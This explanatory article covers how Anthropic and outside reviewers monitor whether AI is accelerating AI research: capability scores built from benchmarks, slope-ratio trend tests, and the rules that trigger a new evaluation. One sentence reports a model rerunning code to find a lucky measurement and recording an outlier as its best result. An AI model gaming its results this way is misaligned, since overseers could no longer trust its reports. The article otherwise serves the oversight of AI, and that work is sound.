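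METR now also tries to estimate the speed-up itself. Newsroom America reported that a heavily redacted study from earlier in November suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Two months before, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had said that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. The pace of progress differs slightly from the speed of individual researchers, which METR used for its tenfold threshold in 2025, but it is much closer to the danger in question than success on programming tasks is. A factor of two would leave a margin of about five, though one uncertain estimate is not enough to work out how fast that margin is shrinking.

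## Anthropic's test for faster capability growth

METR extended a trend to estimate how capable AI models could become within six months. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a monitor to detect a break in the trend instead. It compares how fast the company's models have improved recently with how fast they improved before, and it doesn't predict when they will reach any limit.

Like METR, Anthropic was running out of hard tasks. It used to give each new model a set of AI research problems, and a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up research much. But Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, passed the thresholds on nearly all of the problems, according to its system card. The problems could therefore no longer show that a model was too weak to speed up research much.

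The danger is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. Either a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI dramatically accelerates progress, fitting roughly two years of it into one. The new monitor addresses the second condition. Anthropic reasons that if capability growth is not speeding up at all, AI cannot be speeding it up. If growth does speed up, someone has to find out why.

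### One score from hundreds of benchmarks

The monitor needs a single measure of capability that stays comparable for years, although benchmarks come and go. Anthropic adapted one from the research group Epoch AI, which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when C equals D. This is the same kind of curve that METR fits, except that the difficulty comes from the models' own scores, not from how long people take.

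Suppose a is 0.1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and Model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scores 75% on the easy benchmark and 25% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model's capability is 11 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 11 points below that of the hard one. Model B is therefore 22 points more capable than Model A, even though they have no benchmark in common.

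Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal data to Epoch's, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch's published scores.

The method works badly for a model that scores very high on most benchmarks, as Mythos Preview did. With *a* = 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% on one benchmark adds 0.4 points to the estimated capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 7 points. A few lucky answers on an almost perfect benchmark run can therefore change the estimate a lot.

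### Two lines and the ratio of their slopes

Anthropic plots each model's best score by date and keeps only the models that beat all earlier ones. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and calculates

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The higher figure mostly reflects two models released two months apart. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit can't be used to estimate the line's error.

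Anthropic gave a clearer measure of the jump nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A single line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, less than a month ahead and within the normal scatter.

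If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, the score rose by 8.1 points in two months, which is the 5.8 points above the line plus the 2.3 points the line gained in that time. That is about 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the earlier slope. But a model would also end up 5.8 points above the line after five months of growth at twice the old rate. One high reading isn't enough to tell a step change from a trend break.

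The error bars make the ratio even less certain. Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time, and described the resulting range for Mythos Preview as quite large. For two later models, the range extended 4 to 5 points on either side. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had an independent error of 4 points, the true rise would be between 2.4 and 13.7 points, and the ratio between 1.1 and 6.1. Growth had therefore probably sped up, but the size of the increase was unknown.

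Errors common to both models would cancel, which would narrow that range. But Anthropic's method probably understates the errors. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks changes the result about half as much as choosing a new set would. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It found that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed whole families of benchmarks or groups of models, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method.

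Anthropic also checked for false alarms. A new model might always look like a trend break when it first appears, for instance because testers have not yet built benchmarks hard enough to measure it. To test this, Anthropic refitted the scores as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. If past models had also seemed to break the trend on arrival, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic described this check without giving its result, although it is the closest thing the monitor has to a false-alarm rate. Even a perfect record would be limited evidence, because there were only eight earlier models.

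### Was AI speeding up the research?

Anthropic accepted that its models had improved faster than before, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's most direct argument is that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed the researchers, who said they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This would settle the question if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic withheld the details from the public for commercial reasons. It gave more of them to external reviewers.

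Anthropic also pointed out that the threshold concerns future progress, but the measurement covers only past progress. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in models built later. This is true but not very reassuring, because if weaker models had already doubled the pace of research, Mythos Preview would presumably do at least as much, and the company would have been past its threshold for months. The argument mainly shows that the slope ratio detects faster growth late, just as a hospital's latest accuracy figure describes predictions made three months ago.

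A third reason concerns the gap between productivity and progress. In a staff survey, people estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. However, research also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not increase. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, so that

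progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^k,

then 2 = 40^k gives a k of 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a real fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That makes k about 0.40, so a productivity gain of 5.6 times would be enough to double the pace. How close Anthropic was to its threshold therefore depends largely on k, which nobody has measured well. The fourfold figure is also uncertain, because it came from an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question are not reliable.

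Anthropic's records of its own programming give some support to the idea that programming output can rise without speeding up capability growth. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. Yet the capability trend line stayed straight through 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, though, and some of the benefit to capability could have arrived later.

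Finally, when Anthropic looked into early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the discoveries turned out to be smaller than first reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

The system card bases its overall conclusion mainly on staff's extensive daily use of Mythos Preview. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, it reran identical code many times in search of a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best result. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

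METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed an earlier argument of this kind, which Anthropic made in February, when Opus 4.6 was its strongest model and the capability trend was still a straight line. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### A step or a lasting change

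Later models were better evidence than further analysis of the Mythos Preview data point. Opus 4.7 came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview, but it showed that not every new Anthropic model was ahead of the old trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a bigger model. An increase in size would produce a single jump in capability, after which growth could continue at its old rate.

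Mowshowitz also suspected that Anthropic had evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than usual. The company was using an early version internally on February 24, six weeks before it published the system card. If the delay for Opus 4.6 was only two weeks, the models were really closer to one month apart than two, and growth between them was nearly twice as fast as it appears from the release dates.

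Opus 4.8 followed in May. Anthropic scored it at 155.5 on the same 11 benchmarks, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Neither new Opus model changed the slope ratio, because the calculation includes only models that set a record. The monitor can therefore keep showing an acceleration after growth has returned to normal, until another model beats the record.

In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest score so far. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, had scored 161.3. Anthropic considered the two statistically indistinguishable and again left the newer model out of the ratio. Scores would have risen about 1.1 points in a month at the old rate and 5.6 at the rate of the steepest fitted line, so a gain of 0.8 fits the old rate much better. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the ratio.

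Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Mowshowitz placed it on the higher line that the Mythos models had started. If Opus 5 is a smaller model, as earlier Opus models were, size alone cannot explain why Anthropic's models moved to the higher line. Whatever produced the jump had spread to another line of models within about three months. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and did not see this as a further change in slope.

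The company's August 2026 risk report covered events up to mid-July. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the earlier Opus models followed the line and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher, equal to a little over a month of progress at the old rate. If growth had doubled from April, the newest models' lead over the line would have widened from 5.8 points to about 9.5 by mid-July, or more than eight months of progress at the old rate. A single jump of about five months seems to describe the period better, though with errors of 4 points, either is possible.

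Mowshowitz found the straight line hard to reconcile with how much AI seemed to be helping. One possible explanation is that progress is getting harder. Suppose people alone would now add only 7 points a year, and AI doubles that to 14. The graph would show no acceleration, even though half of the progress depended on AI. Mowshowitz thought an explanation of this kind was a stretch, but it weakens Anthropic's reasoning that a straight line rules out a large effect of AI. Anthropic's threshold avoids the problem only because it is defined relative to the rate of progress before AI began to help.

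The risk report also included results from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. A straight line from Mythos Preview in April to Model 2 in mid-July reaches 85% about nine months later. That projection is very weak, because the score fell before it rose, and because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowered that model's score in particular.

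According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in the same report that the pace of progress had not doubled, but that it was less confident of this than before. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research. Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning. The outcome it fears most is AI research speeding up so much that a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

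In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1's effect on its research was "in line with current trends", and METR's tests supported this judgment. If the doubling suggested by METR's redacted November study is real, Anthropic has since reached the level its monitor was supposed to detect.

### Rules for evaluating a model again

A monitor like this is useful only if some rule determines when its results trigger a new evaluation. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on all its models, and in February 2026 it expected to do so every three to six months. It must also publish a new discussion of the risks whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. Earlier versions of the policy left less to judgement. They required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that accounts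 for more efficient training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

The February and August 2026 risk reports were six months apart, so without the event rule, Mythos Preview could have gone without a published assessment until August. But release is a late trigger for this danger, because a model can speed up research as soon as staff start using it. For the first six weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, the main formal safeguard was a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic carried out before allowing widespread access. Anthropic also carried out a 24-hour review for Model 2, which it never planned to release.

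Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to projecting a trend. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with regular evaluations of the strongest models and extra attention to any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. Both versions use early-warning evaluations, meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In the 2025 version, the alert threshold marks the point at which a model could reach that level before the next round of tests, so setting it requires an estimate of how fast capability could grow.

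The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that they choose themselves. The code's examples of trigger points are based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. Developers also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached, but the code does not include such forecasts among its examples of trigger points.

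| Rule | Dates | Events | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model | The slope ratio tracks growth but sets no test date |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular evaluations, with no fixed interval | A model that may be exceptionally more capable | Alert threshold allows for growth before the next evaluation |
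| EU code, July 2025 | Updated reports at least every 6 months for the most capable models | Market release and triggers such as training compute or user access | Estimated date of reaching the next risk tier |

Anthropic's scores can be used to estimate how far below a capability limit an alert threshold would have to be. If a developer evaluates its models every six months and capability rises by 13.6 points a year, the threshold has to be at least 6.8 points below the limit. Allowing for one more jump like Mythos Preview's adds 5.8 points, which makes the margin 12.6 points. At the ordinary rate of growth, the alert would come about 11 months before capability reached the limit. The developer would have to take it seriously even though most such alerts would come long before any danger.
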